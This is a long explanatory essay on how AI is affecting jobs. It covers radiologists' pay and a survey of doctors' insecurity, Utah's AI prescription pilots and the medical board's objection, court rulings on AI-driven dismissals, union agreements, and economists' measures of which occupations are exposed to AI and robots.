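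So far, American radiologists' pay shows no sign that their expertise is losing value. A 9 percent rise would fit Autor and Thompson's first case, in which AI takes over the easier tasks, such as measuring a tumour, and leaves the harder ones. It would also fit a shortage unrelated to AI. The two explanations are hard to tell apart while AI does mostly minor tasks.

The second case becomes more likely once AI can interpret a scan, not just measure things on it. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, points out that earlier inventions such as MRI gave radiologists more to interpret, whereas AI can begin to do the interpreting. She thinks radiologists will still need the skill, because people can't safely hand over a task unless they understand it well enough to notice when the machine is wrong.

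If she is right, experienced radiologists could stay scarce for a long time, because beginners will have fewer simple scans to practise on. Outsourcing is already having a similar effect. More than half of British department heads worry that trainees are losing opportunities to learn because outside companies read so many scans, and those companies tend to take the simpler ones. This may benefit people who already have the skill, at the expense of those trying to learn it.

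### Do doctors feel safe?

*Exploring the impact of AI technostress on physicians' job insecurity and performance* (Liu, Lin and Ko, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of 400 doctors at three hospitals in Taiwan. The doctors rated three statements, including "I am not sure if I can keep my job", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 2.7, which the researchers class as low, but it is not far below the midpoint of 3, so many doctors must have been unsure or worried.

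Doctors who considered their hospital's AI reliable felt less secure in their jobs, even after the researchers accounted for how complicated the AI was and how much extra work it caused. The researchers had expected the opposite, because earlier studies had found that unreliable technology causes stress. The result makes sense if doctors are thinking about replacement, since a tool that often fails is unlikely to replace them.

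A threat to self-esteem predicted insecurity much more strongly. The researchers use this term for a doctor's feeling that AI makes their knowledge matter less and that others may stop seeing their judgement as central. After allowing for the other factors, a typical step up on this measure went with insecurity about 0.4 points higher on the five-point scale. On its own, the measure accounted for about 37 percent of the differences in insecurity between doctors, compared with about 4 percent for the AI's reliability.

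The first result is less informative than it looks because the two measures overlap. Someone who thinks that AI makes her clinical skills less important is already close to doubting the future of her job. Röder's survey of office workers had the same problem, because replaceability was the best predictor of insecurity. The Taiwanese survey also collected data at only one point in time, so it can't show whether feeling less valued makes doctors insecure or whether insecure doctors more readily feel that AI devalues them.

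None of the three statements about job insecurity mentioned AI or a shortage. A third of the doctors were still in training, and some of them may have been worried about finding a permanent post rather than about AI. Departmental secretaries gave the questionnaires to about half of the doctors at each hospital, and most of the researchers worked for the same hospital group. The answers were anonymous, but some doctors may have been reluctant to admit that they felt insecure.

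Liu and colleagues also found that doctors who felt less secure in their jobs rated their own performance more highly, once the researchers accounted for job satisfaction. They suggest these doctors work harder to prove their worth. But three of the five performance questions were about whether AI helped the doctor work better. A doctor impressed by AI may say it helps her and worry that it will replace her, without working any harder.

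Liu and colleagues cite a survey of 325 medical students in which 72 percent thought AI could reduce medical errors and 40 percent worried that it might devalue the profession. Students may well be right to worry more than established doctors, because they still have years of training ahead.

Doctors can also have secure jobs and not want to stay in them. In Britain, 98 percent of heads of radiology departments worry that the shortage is affecting their staff's morale, stress and burnout, and 77 percent of the specialists who left the NHS in 2025 were under 60. In the United States, the share of radiologists who stop practising each year rose from 1.1 percent in 2014 to 2.5 percent in 2022. The ACR thinks burnout may be a reason. AI that took over some of the work might make it easier for these doctors to stay.

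## Do licences, laws and contracts protect jobs?

Britain's shortage of radiologists protects their jobs, but better software could end the shortage. A law requiring a radiologist to read every scan would protect those jobs however good the software became, until legislators changed it. Workers who feel protected by the law may have either of two kinds of rule in mind, and each kind protects different people.

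Some rules reserve a task for a qualified human. Occupational licences do this most directly, since it is illegal, for example, to practise medicine without one. Other rules protect an employee whatever her tasks are. If the law requires a pharmacist to check every prescription a hospital fills, the hospital must employ a pharmacist, but it can replace the one it has with a cheaper one. If instead dismissal law protects the pharmacist but no rule reserves her task, the hospital may have to keep her until she retires, but it can give her work to AI and leave her post empty after she goes.

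The table includes works councils, which are elected bodies that represent employees to management in Germany and several other European countries.

| Rule | How it slows displacement | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Occupational licence | Only licence holders may do the task | The state makes an exception for AI, or customers do the task themselves |
| Required sign-off | A qualified person must approve the result | One person approves far more results than before |
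| Liability | Employers keep people to catch costly errors | Insurers agree to cover AI's errors |
| Dismissal law | Employers need a lawful reason | Employers pay compensation, or wait for people to leave |
| Works council | Management must consult before it makes changes | The council delays cuts but can't forbid them |
| Union agreement | The contract limits automation or sets staffing levels | The contract expires, or work moves to firms without a union |
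| Public-sector post | Governments rarely dismiss permanent staff | Governments leave posts empty when people retire |

### Utah's exceptions for AI

American states license doctors, and their laws allow only licensed professionals to prescribe. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax such a rule for one company and one product for up to 12 months, if the agency that regulates the field agrees. It can then grant up to two one-year extensions, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

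In January 2026 the company Doctronic began using an AI chatbot to renew prescriptions under such an agreement. A patient chooses from about 190 medicines, including drugs for blood pressure and diabetes, answers some questions and pays $4. The AI may not start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled drug. In return for these limits, Utah agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against the company, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

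The plan was for doctors to withdraw gradually. In each group of medicines, Doctronic's doctors review the first 250 requests before anything goes to a pharmacy, and the next 1,000 afterwards. The AI then works alone, referring requests to a clinician only in cases its rules specify. The office originally asked for doctors to review 250 renewals across all medicines, but later tightened the requirement.

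Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), an article on the pilot, gives figures that Doctronic reported to the state and Utah journalists obtained. Between January and September, patients made 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. If a renewal takes a doctor five minutes, all 2,317 would take one doctor about five weeks. The pilot is very unlikely to have put any doctor out of work, so it matters mainly as a precedent.

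In October another company, Nolla Health, began letting its AI issue new prescriptions for acne. The AI assesses a questionnaire and a scan of the patient's face, and can prescribe only creams and other skin treatments. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes the company's three stages, and the last column of the table is calculated from them.

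| Stage | Patients | What doctors do | Reviews per 100 prescriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two doctors approve each prescription before the patient receives it | 200 |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One doctor reviews each prescription afterwards, at least weekly | 100 |
| 3 | All later patients | A doctor reviews a 10 percent sample every month | 10, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a doctor |

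At an ordinary clinic, 100 prescriptions take 100 decisions by a doctor or another licensed prescriber. The first stage therefore takes more of doctors' attention than normal practice, though checking a case is quicker than seeing a patient. In the third stage, doctors look at about a tenth as many cases. The company can move to the next stage only with written approval from the state, at least 95 percent agreement between the AI and the doctors, and no serious harm to a patient. The first two stages together last at least twelve weeks, so the third can't begin before the end of December 2026.

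Utah still requires a licensed doctor's name on every prescription. But the doctor can approve a renewal either directly or by setting the protocol that the AI follows, so her name may appear on prescriptions she has never seen. Very few doctors are needed to satisfy a rule that a doctor must be responsible. Adam Oskowitz, a doctor and co-founder of Doctronic, hopes that AI will let each doctor manage thousands more patients, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). If each doctor could look after 4,000 patients instead of 2,000, the same patients would need half as many doctors.

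### The medical board's objection

Utah's doctors could not keep prescription refills to themselves. The state's medical licensing board, made up of eight doctors and three physician assistants, learned of the Doctronic agreement only after the service had started. In a letter dated 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called refills "a task reserved for properly licensed medical practitioners" and asked the state to suspend the programme immediately.

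The state refused, and the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that each agreement was a controlled test of whether a company could use AI safely enough to earn temporary relief from the rules. The board has since set up a working group that reviews proposals with the AI office. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the office's director, Zach Boyd, said that board members had helped develop the Nolla pilot. Board members can comment on a proposal, but the official who must sign the agreement usually heads a separate agency, the Division of Professional Licensing.

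How well a licence protects a job therefore depends on its support among the politicians who can change it. Utah's legislature had already given the AI office the power to make exceptions to the rule on prescribing, so it did not need a repeal, which doctors might have fought in public. The office can withdraw an exception at any time, so doctors could get the task back if a pilot went badly.

Companies can choose the state with the most flexible rules. Oskowitz said in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that Utah had the "most mature AI sandbox", meaning a programme in which regulators relax rules for a supervised trial. Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, and lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have proposed licensing AI medical services outright. The federal Food and Drug Administration might still decide that it should regulate such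 tools instead of the states. Doctronic's executives wouldn't say whether they had asked the agency for permission.

Regulators outside medicine have also approved AI providers. In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority for England and Wales approved an AI-based law firm, and the firm won in court in 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court* (2026).

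### A state that reserved therapy for humans

In August 2025, Illinois barred anyone from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it. Therapists may use AI for administrative work such as scheduling and notes, but may not use it to make therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients, or write treatment plans that no professional has reviewed. Violations carry fines of up to $10,000 each. The same year, Utah passed a law that requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI and limits their use of personal information, which gave companies a defined way to sell them.

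The Illinois law prevents a clinic from replacing its therapists with a chatbot. It does much less to stop people from talking to a general-purpose chatbot about their marriage instead of booking a session, because it covers services that present themselves as therapy and exempts self-help materials and peer support. It also lets therapists use AI to save time on paperwork and see more clients each. If many people are waiting for a therapist, that probably won't lead to job losses.

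Licences generally restrict who may sell a service but leave customers free to do the work themselves. No one needs a licence to draft their own will or fill in their own tax return. Licensing therefore protects lawyers from unqualified competitors, but not from clients who ask AI to write a contract.

### Do licensed occupations lose fewer jobs?

The evidence from payrolls and surveys is indirect. In payroll data from Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the early-career gap was large in professional, information and financial services and small in education, health and public administration, where many workers need a licence or hold a public post. Lawyers also feared displacement much less than software developers did.

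Other explanations fit both results. Demand for healthcare has grown for reasons unrelated to AI, and professional services include many licensed lawyers and accountants. Medical secretaries work in the same hospitals and clinics as doctors but don't need a licence, and their numbers have also grown quickly. Growing demand for healthcare therefore seems to protect jobs even without a licence, and it may explain some of the security that doctors credit to the law.

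A better test would follow the same occupation in places with different rules. Oregon, for example, licenses people who prepare tax returns for pay, and most other American states do not. Researchers could use difference-in-differences to compare tax preparers' employment and pay in Oregon and in states without this requirement, before and after ChatGPT's release. If licences protect jobs from AI, employment should have fallen less in Oregon. The test would be hard to run because one state has few tax preparers, and its economy may have changed in other ways.

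Even a clear result might not apply to doctors. A tax preparer's customers can easily switch to software, while a patient who needs a prescription can't legally write her own. Pay could also mislead. Licensed workers generally earn more than similar unlicensed workers, partly because licensing keeps competitors out, and the higher pay gives employers more reason to automate whatever the law allows.

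### The case against reserving work, and the reply

Rules that reserve work for people make that work scarcer and more expensive. Boyd defended the Utah pilots by pointing to the state's shortage of health workers, long waiting times and high prices. To justify its pilots, the Utah Department of Commerce estimates that up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access to behavioural healthcare, which includes treatment for mental illness and addiction. Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, argued that dermatologists who see fewer simple acne cases would have more time for skin cancer.

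Critics of licensing add that the people who write and defend the rules often benefit from them. Every member of Utah's medical board named in the letter holds a professional qualification that the pilot could make less valuable. That interest is a reason to check their arguments carefully, but it isn't evidence that they are wrong. A company that sells AI renewals has at least as strong an interest on the other side.

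The board's main argument was that a doctor who renews a prescription also reassesses the patient, and can notice that they have developed a side effect, started another drug or no longer need the medicine. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary of their article in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Jaiswal and colleagues found nothing in the public documents to show that Doctronic's AI can see laboratory results or doctors' notes. Some medicines on its list, such as the thyroid drug levothyroxine, need blood tests to be safe, and the AI can't refer a worrying result to a doctor if it never receives the result.

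The safety record so far doesn't strongly support either side. Doctronic reports that its AI agrees with doctors 97 percent of the time and that no patient has come to harm. In 13 of the renewals that doctors reviewed, there were safety concerns and both reviewers disagreed with the AI. The state is using ten volunteer clinicians instead of an official auditor to check the company's figures.

Small pilots also can't rule out rare harms. If none of Nolla's first 100 patients suffers serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 percent. After 500 patients without serious harm, it could be as high as about 0.6 percent. That may be enough evidence for acne creams, which rarely do serious damage, but it would not be enough for heart medicine, so results from one pilot are little help in deciding whether to allow another.

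Whether the access argument succeeds depends on what patients would have done otherwise. A patient who can't get an appointment and would have stopped taking her blood pressure tablets is probably better off with a four-dollar renewal, but one who would have seen her doctor loses a check-up. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the office had only anecdotes about benefits in spring 2026 because it had scheduled most measurements for later phases.

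Accountability is a separate argument from safety, because even a very accurate system will sometimes be wrong. Jaiswal and colleagues point out that when a doctor makes the mistake, the patient knows whom to pursue, because the doctor is a named person with a licence, a board and an insurer. If an automated renewal is wrong, responsibility could fall on the developer, the doctor who reviewed an earlier batch, the state, the pharmacy or the patient who accepted the terms of service.

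Utah requires a named doctor and insurance that covers AI's errors. For Nolla, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also forbids user terms that limit the company's liability for physical, medical or legal harm. Doctronic's terms, by contrast, capped damages and sent disputes to individual arbitration, according to Jaiswal and colleagues. The Stanford professor Michelle Mello said in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts had not worked out who is liable in such cases, mostly because nobody had asked them to.

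The safety argument could protect many jobs for as long as AI makes more mistakes than doctors, but Utah's pilots are partly meant to find out when that stops being true. The accountability argument would hold even if AI made no mistakes, but it only supports having someone answer for each decision, and one doctor can answer for a great many. Mello has also warned that officials who approve one use of AI soon accept far more of it than they had planned. Doctors who count on their licence may find that it only delays the loss of routine work by some years.

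### Court rulings on dismissals

Dismissal law can protect workers even when AI can do their jobs. In April 2026 the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court in eastern China published a ruling on a technology worker, named only as Zhou, whose employer had dismissed him because AI could do his job. The court upheld a lower court's decision that the dismissal was unlawful (OPB, *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI*, 2026).

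Chinese employers may end a contract for certain reasons, such as business difficulties or a major change in circumstances that makes the contract impossible to fulfil. The lower court found that doing the work more cheaply with AI was neither. The company had offered Zhou another post, but the court found the pay cut too large for the offer to be reasonable, according to Global Neighbours' *Chinese courts rule companies cannot fire workers simply to replace them*.

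The Chinese court ruling on AI layoffs protects workers less than some headlines implied. Swezey (2026), in *Chinese court rules firms can't lay off workers on AI grounds*, reported that companies can't dismiss people just to replace them with AI. But a company that is losing money may still have a lawful reason to dismiss them, and the ruling doesn't stop it from giving their work to AI afterwards. The court published the case as one of its "typical examples", according to the Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026), and such examples can influence other Chinese courts but don't bind them.

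*Chinese Court Sets Limits on AI-Driven Firings* (Jungco, 2026) reports that the employer had to pay more than 260,000 yuan, or about $38,000. A company can treat such a payment as a cost of automating. If it replaced a worker who cost $30,000 a year with software that cost $5,000, it would recover the $38,000 in about a year and a half.

An Australian earning $155,000 won an unfair-dismissal case over AI in 2026. According to Information Age's *Worker on $155k wins unfair dismissal over AI* (2026), the company had already decided to dismiss him. Australian employers often have to consult workers before making them redundant, so the company was probably at fault for how it handled the dismissal. If so, another company could avoid the same result by consulting its staff earlier.

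German employers must consult their works council when they plan to introduce AI, and for large job cuts they usually have to negotiate a plan that includes severance pay. The council can make cuts slower and more expensive.

American law offers much less protection, because most employers can dismiss people without giving a reason. Workers at Meta therefore alleged that AI had discriminated against them in choosing whom to dismiss, not that it had taken over their work. In July 2026 a federal judge, William Orrick, declined to block 26 of the dismissals because the workers could not show how the company had made its decisions, according to The News International's *Can you prove AI fired you?* (2026).

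### What unions have negotiated

The Writers Guild of America, which represents film and television writers, struck for almost five months before reaching an agreement with the Hollywood studios in September 2023. Under that agreement, AI can't be credited as a writer, and a studio can't use an AI draft to reduce a human writer's credit. Writers need the studio's consent to use AI, and a studio can't force them to use it. A studio must also tell writers when material it gives them was generated by AI.

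These terms protect the pay and credit of writers studios hire, but they don't oblige studios to commission as many scripts as before. The agreement also expired on 1 May 2026, so the writers had to negotiate for the same protections again, by which time AI could write much better than in 2023.

Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts won stricter terms in a six-year contract, which their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, ratified in February 2025. Until 30 September 2030, employers may not bring in fully automated equipment, which works without a person. They may add semi-automated cranes only under agreed conditions, which by most accounts include hiring extra dockworkers. The contract mainly covers cranes and vehicles, not generative AI, but it directly limits replacing workers with machines.

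Both unions could shut down an entire industry. In October 2024 the dockworkers closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days, and shipping companies could not quickly send all their cargo elsewhere. Few workers in the occupations that have lost the most work to AI have that power. Only about 6 percent of American private-sector workers belong to a union, and a freelance translator who refuses to correct machine drafts can lose the work to someone in another country.

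### People who have not been hired yet

Dismissal law does almost nothing for someone looking for a first job. Employers have so far responded to AI mainly by hiring less, and a person who was never hired can't challenge a dismissal in court. Strict dismissal rules could even hurt applicants, because an employer that expects AI to do a job in two years may not want to hire someone it can't easily let go.

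Licences are better for newcomers in that a hospital legally required to have a pharmacist must hire a new one when the old one retires. But newcomers must first spend years and often a lot of money qualifying for work that a regulator might open to AI before they finish. They also need simple cases to learn on, and Utah is letting AI handle those first.

Staffing rules can help more, because they apply to positions rather than the people who hold them. For most television series, the Hollywood writers' 2023 agreement set a minimum of three writers for a season of six episodes or fewer, five for seven to twelve episodes, and six for longer seasons. Three of them must be writer-producers, who are usually experienced, so a studio making a six-episode series could meet the minimum without hiring a beginner.

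## Is mentally demanding work safer than manual work?

Few waiters or cleaners have a licence or a strong union, and some don't expect the nature of their work to protect them either. The restaurant workers in Ghosh and colleagues' study who expected AI to take over their manual jobs assumed that mentally demanding jobs were safer. Economists gave this idea some support for decades, but their reasons depended on what computers could do at the time.

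### The routine-task theory

In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit rules. They predicted that computers would affect each of four groups of tasks differently.

| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| Mental | Record-keeping, calculation, simple customer service: computers replace people | Medical diagnosis, legal writing, persuading, managing: computers make people more productive |
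| Manual | Sorting, repetitive assembly: computers replace people | Cleaning, truck driving: computers have little effect |

On this theory, a bank teller is more at risk from computers than a cleaner, even though the teller does desk work. But only non-routine mental work benefits from computers, so doctors, lawyers and managers have the best prospects.

Autor and colleagues tested the theory on American employment from 1960 to 1998. They scored groups of workers by how much of each kind of task their jobs involved, setting the 1960 average at 50. By 1998 the average had risen to about 59 for non-routine analytical work and fallen to about 44 for routine mental work, with the largest shift in the industries that adopted computers fastest. Non-routine manual work also fell, to about 41, even though it was hard to automate. Most of that drop came before 1980.

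The theory rested on the philosopher Michael Polanyi's observation that "we can know more than we can tell". A doctor can recognise an illness without being able to list the steps, so nobody could write a program to do the same. In a footnote, the economists mentioned neural networks, software that learns patterns from examples, but thought they had contributed little to the spread of computers up to then. Language models are neural networks, and they can learn to draft a contract without anyone writing down the rules.

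### Frey and Osborne's estimates

Ten years later, Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013) argued that machine learning and mobile robots had already weakened the distinction. They expected machines to take over legal writing and truck driving soon, but not persuasion.

In "The Future of Employment" (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations as automatable or not. They then trained a statistical model on those 70, using O\*NET ratings of characteristics such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion, and applied it to all 702 occupations in their data to predict each one's probability of automation. They estimated that about 47 percent of American employment was at high risk, perhaps within a decade or two. Low-paid occupations and those that required little education tended to have the highest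 probabilities.

The model's estimates sometimes contradicted the labels that researchers had used to train it. American Action Forum's *Understanding job loss predictions from artificial intelligence* notes that the researchers had labeled waiters as not automatable, yet the model gave them a 94 percent probability of automation. Hotel and household cleaners, also labeled not automatable, received 69 percent, while judicial law clerks, labeled automatable, received only 41 percent. A model can correct a mistaken label, so disagreement alone doesn't prove it wrong, but the disagreement is relevant to waiters who fear replacement because of the 94 percent estimate.

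Recent job losses only partly match the estimates. Frey and Osborne gave credit authorizers, checkers and clerks a 97 percent chance of automation, and that occupation has shrunk the most. But they gave radio and television announcers only 10 percent and sales engineers less than half a percent, and both have lost many jobs. Medical secretaries, at 81 percent, have grown in number. The government chose these occupations because it expected AI to affect them, so they are not a fair sample of all 702.

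### How language models changed the ranking

The measures that economists use now describe chatbots, and they rank many occupations very differently from earlier ones. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) matched 200,000 American conversations with Microsoft's Copilot from the first nine months of 2024 to the work activities listed in O\*NET. An activity counts towards an occupation's score only if people used Copilot for it often enough. Its weight is then multiplied by the share of tasks the AI completed and the share in which it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity. If those shares are 90 and 40 percent, the activity contributes 0.36 of its weight, so even the highest scores are well below 1.

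The table sets the published scores beside the 2013 estimates. Microsoft's scores here are averages for groups of related occupations.

| Occupation | Frey and Osborne's probability of automation (2013) | Group in Microsoft's measure | Microsoft's score (2024 data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant cooks | 0.96 | Cooks and food preparation workers | 0.15 |
| Waiters | 0.94 | Food and drink servers | 0.20 |
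| Hotel and household cleaners | 0.69 | Building cleaning and pest control workers | 0.08 |
| Computer programmers | 0.48 | Computer occupations | 0.29 |
| Financial analysts | 0.23 | Financial specialists | 0.23 |
| Electricians | 0.15 | Construction trades workers | 0.07 |
| Writers | 0.038 | Media and communication workers | 0.38 |
| Lawyers | 0.035 | Lawyers, judges and related workers | 0.17 |

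The two sets of numbers measure different things, so only the rankings are worth comparing. Writers went from almost the safest of the eight to the most exposed, while cooks and cleaners moved towards the bottom. Electricians are low in both rankings. But the order did not simply reverse, because waiters still score slightly above lawyers. Much of a waiter's job is answering customers' questions, which chatbots do well, but chatbots can't bring food to the table.

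Anthropic's measure of observed exposure separates the two kinds of work more sharply. Programmers score 75 percent and, according to CBS News, financial and investment analysts score 57 percent. Cooks, bartenders and dishwashers are among the 30 percent of workers who score zero. Just before ChatGPT came out, people in the most exposed quarter of the workforce earned 47 percent more on average than people with no exposure. In Microsoft's data, however, pay and exposure were only weakly related. Claude's users write a lot of code, while Copilot's users ask for more everyday information, which may explain part of the difference.

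These scores do not show that cooks became safer from machines between 2013 and 2024. Frey and Osborne included mobile robots in their estimates, while the newer measures cover chatbots, so a cook's low score on them does not reflect the risk from kitchen machines. Tomlinson and colleagues even excluded physical tasks when they calculated what AI could do by itself, since software that produces text can't do them.

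Their data do show how chatbots might affect cooks. They scored occupations both on the activities people wanted help with and on the activities the AI carried out itself. Restaurant cooks ranked higher than 76 percent of occupations on the first measure but only 12 percent on the second. A chatbot can suggest a recipe, but the cook still has to make it. Many of the conversations about cooking probably came from people making dinner at home, so they are weak evidence about restaurant kitchens.

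### What is hard for people and what is hard for machines

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that computers could match adults on some intelligence tests much more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. A person needs years to learn contract law but almost no instruction to carry soup across a crowded room. A language model can learn from millions of contracts, but there is no comparable record of how people move their hands when they carry soup.

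Mental demand is a poor guide to job safety because it reflects how hard work is for a person, not for AI. It matters more whether the work exists as text or data and whether someone can easily check the result. A programmer can run a new function and see within seconds whether it works. A manager who opens a second shop may not know for years whether it was a good decision, and even then can't be sure what caused the result.

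The economist Luis Garicano uses the term "autonomy threshold" for the level of ability at which AI can complete a task alone. Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026) compares it to the difference between cruise control and a car that drives itself. Below the threshold AI helps a worker, and above it AI can replace her. Messier work has a higher threshold. According to Coy, in *May Your Job Be Messy*, Garicano says AI is already crossing it for tasks that include writing a function in a well-specified program and drafting a routine contract clause. Both take years of training to do well.

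Some mentally demanding desk work, such as engineering, still involves little AI use. Language models could in theory speed up about 85 percent of the tasks in architecture and engineering, but Euronews' *How AI will reshape work* (2026) reports that actual use came to 5 percent of that potential, or about 4 percent of tasks. In computing and mathematics, Anthropic found a potential of 94 percent and actual use of 33 percent. Engineers often work in specialised software, and a mistake in a bridge may go unnoticed until it is expensive to fix. Their low exposure may therefore last only until AI works well inside that software.

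Some work also needs a person whom others trust. In Garicano's account, people don't share what they know with someone they distrust, and somebody must be liable when a decision harms a customer. People who can't tell whether a decision was right also judge whether the process was fair. These needs protect judges and head teachers, but they can also protect carers, and have little to do with how mentally demanding the work is.

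### When employers can split a job

In their book *Messy Jobs* (2026), Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu argue that AI can automate a task without automating the whole job, as Chicago Booth Review reports. Whether that protects the worker depends on how hard it is to separate the task from the rest of the job.

Suppose a solicitor spends five hours on each case, three drafting documents and two advising the client. With AI as an assistant, drafting takes two hours instead of three, so the case takes four. If the firm instead let AI draft alone, the solicitor would spend two hours advising, plus some time telling the AI what the client wants and finding out what it has written.

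| Arrangement | Solicitor's hours per case | Solicitors needed for the work of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5 | 10 |
| AI assists with drafting | 4 | 8 |
| AI drafts alone, handover takes half an hour | 2.5 | 5 |
| AI drafts alone, handover takes three hours | 5 | 10 |

If the handover takes less than two hours, the firm saves time by splitting the job. If it takes longer, the firm does better to keep drafting and advising together and use AI as an assistant. The difficulty of the work affects this choice only when it makes the handover longer.

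Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) use a formal model of a job with two tasks. When the tasks are easy to separate, which they call a weak bundle, AI takes over one of them and the human job becomes narrower. Workers then lose out if a lower price doesn't raise demand for the product enough. In a strong bundle, AI improves the work but a person remains in the job, and workers keep more of the revenue.

A strong bundle doesn't guarantee that everyone keeps their job. In the invented firm, AI that only assists still reduces the work from enough for ten solicitors to enough for eight, unless clients bring more cases. Bundling also protects people only while handovers take a lot of effort, and AI may make them easier. For example, an AI that sat in on the client meeting would need hardly any briefing. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) cites work by the economist Joshua Gans showing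 that AI can change which tasks belong to a job without fully automating any of them, by changing how much effort it takes to pass information from one task to another.

Garicano considers this kind of unbundling a bigger threat than automation. If splitting jobs becomes cheap, he thinks, the remaining work may be so simple that many more people can do it, and pay collapses. He admits there is little good research on which bundles will last. The theory fits the losses among translators and call-centre staff, whose work is easy to hand over, but economists developed it after those losses had begun, so it has predicted little so far.

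### Kiosks, kitchen machines and serving robots

Taking orders, carrying plates, noticing when customers are unhappy and handling the bill are also separate tasks within one job, that of a waiter. An ordering screen can take over the orders and the bill, because both consist of information, and leave the other tasks to the waiter.

Large fast-food chains installed ordering kiosks in many of their restaurants during the 2010s, so there has been time for an effect on jobs to appear. American restaurants and bars employed about 12 million people in early 2020, just before the pandemic closed many of them, and they had regained that number by 2024. Kiosks haven't eliminated the need for restaurant staff, but it's hard to know whether employment would otherwise have been higher unless we compare restaurants that installed them with similar ones that didn't.

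Restaurant chains have reported that customers order more food at a screen than at a till, which gives the kitchen more work. Table-service restaurants recovered more slowly from the pandemic than fast-food ones. If diners switch from table service to counter service, waiters lose work even though no machine can do their job. The total number of restaurant jobs would not show that loss.

Kitchen machines work best where the surroundings never change. Autor and colleagues cite the economist Herbert Simon's observation that controlling the environment can substitute for flexibility. A robot arm can lower a basket of chips into hot oil because the basket and the oil are always in the same place. Cleaning up afterwards is much harder to automate because every mess is different. Dishwashing machines avoided this problem decades ago by enclosing the dishes in a box, but a person still has to load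 them.

The serving robots in Mejia and colleagues' study carried trays, but staff still had to unload the plates. That saves effort more than time, so it gives a restaurant little reason to cut staff. A robot that could also unload plates safely would give it more reason to.

*The future of employment*, a set of slides on British occupations that shares its title with Frey and Osborne's paper, predicted that demand for waiters would grow despite the scope for automation. The reasons given were that waiters were cheaper than robots and that restaurants could charge more for service by people. This reasoning applies better to restaurants where people spend the evening than to those where they have a quick lunch.

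Restaurant workers' fear of being replaced by AI or robots has little support so far. Worry about AI was highest in consumer and leisure services in the Boston Fed's survey, but people in those jobs have other reasons to feel insecure.

### General-purpose robots

Factories have used robots for decades, but Anthropic notes that studies of their effect on jobs reach opposite conclusions. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that American areas with more robots lost jobs and pay, while Graetz and Michaels found no significant loss in total employment across 17 countries. Both findings can be right if robots hurt some places and workers and help others.

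Industrial robots mostly repeat one movement at one station. Companies are now trying to build general-purpose robots, often shaped like people, that can learn many tasks and work in places designed for humans. By 2025 such robots were moving crates in an American warehouse and loading metal parts at a BMW plant in South Carolina. These jobs are still fairly predictable, since the objects are similar each time and the company can arrange the space around the machine. A hotel cleaner, by contrast, finds a different mess in every room, and an electrician may have to work in a cramped roof space among wires that someone else installed badly.

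These robots learn from examples, as language models do, so their abilities could improve quickly. One obstacle is that developers can't download recordings of skilled hands the way they can text. Many make the recordings by paying people to guide robots through tasks, which takes time and money.

Cost matters too, because a company can give chatbots to thousands of office workers in a day but has to buy, install and repair each robot. Suppose a cleaner costs an employer $35,000 a year. A $50,000 robot that lasts five years and needs $10,000 of maintenance a year costs $20,000 annually, so it pays for itself only if it does at least 57 percent of the cleaner's work. The employer also has to find someone to do the rest, which may be small tasks spread over several buildings.

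Manual workers may therefore have more warning than office workers, but that does not mean their occupations will grow. In projections published in 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected cleaning and grounds maintenance jobs to grow by 2 percent over ten years, compared with 3.1 percent for all occupations, and office support jobs to fall by 3.9 percent. Anthropic points out that past official forecasts for occupations have been little more accurate than extending earlier trends.

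### Demanding tasks inside an exposed occupation

The government expects some of the more mentally demanding occupations to do better than others that are also highly exposed to AI. TechInformed reports that the government puts both web developers and customer service representatives in its highest exposure category, but forecasts that between 2025 and 2035 employment will grow by nearly 4 percent for developers and fall by 5 percent for representatives. It expects the number of data scientists to increase by 35 percent, partly because companies need people to build AI systems. This growth forecast reflects demand, and a data scientist's work could be just as difficult if the occupation were shrinking.

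Law allows a closer comparison, because lawyers and paralegals work on the same cases and AI can speed up document review for both. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *AI impacts in BLS employment projections*, an older forecast, projects that employment will grow by 5.2 percent for lawyers and 1.2 percent for paralegals by 2033. Microsoft's scores rank them the other way round, with lawyers and judges at 0.17 and legal support workers at 0.06. Lawyers also have a licence and the right to represent clients in court, so their better forecast doesn't show that harder thinking protects them.

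AI often takes over the part of a job that used to require the most training. Until recently, for example, software engineers spent much of their time writing code. They still have jobs, but Noahpinion's *Salarymen, specialists, and small businesses* describes them as now mainly checking and maintaining code that AI has written.

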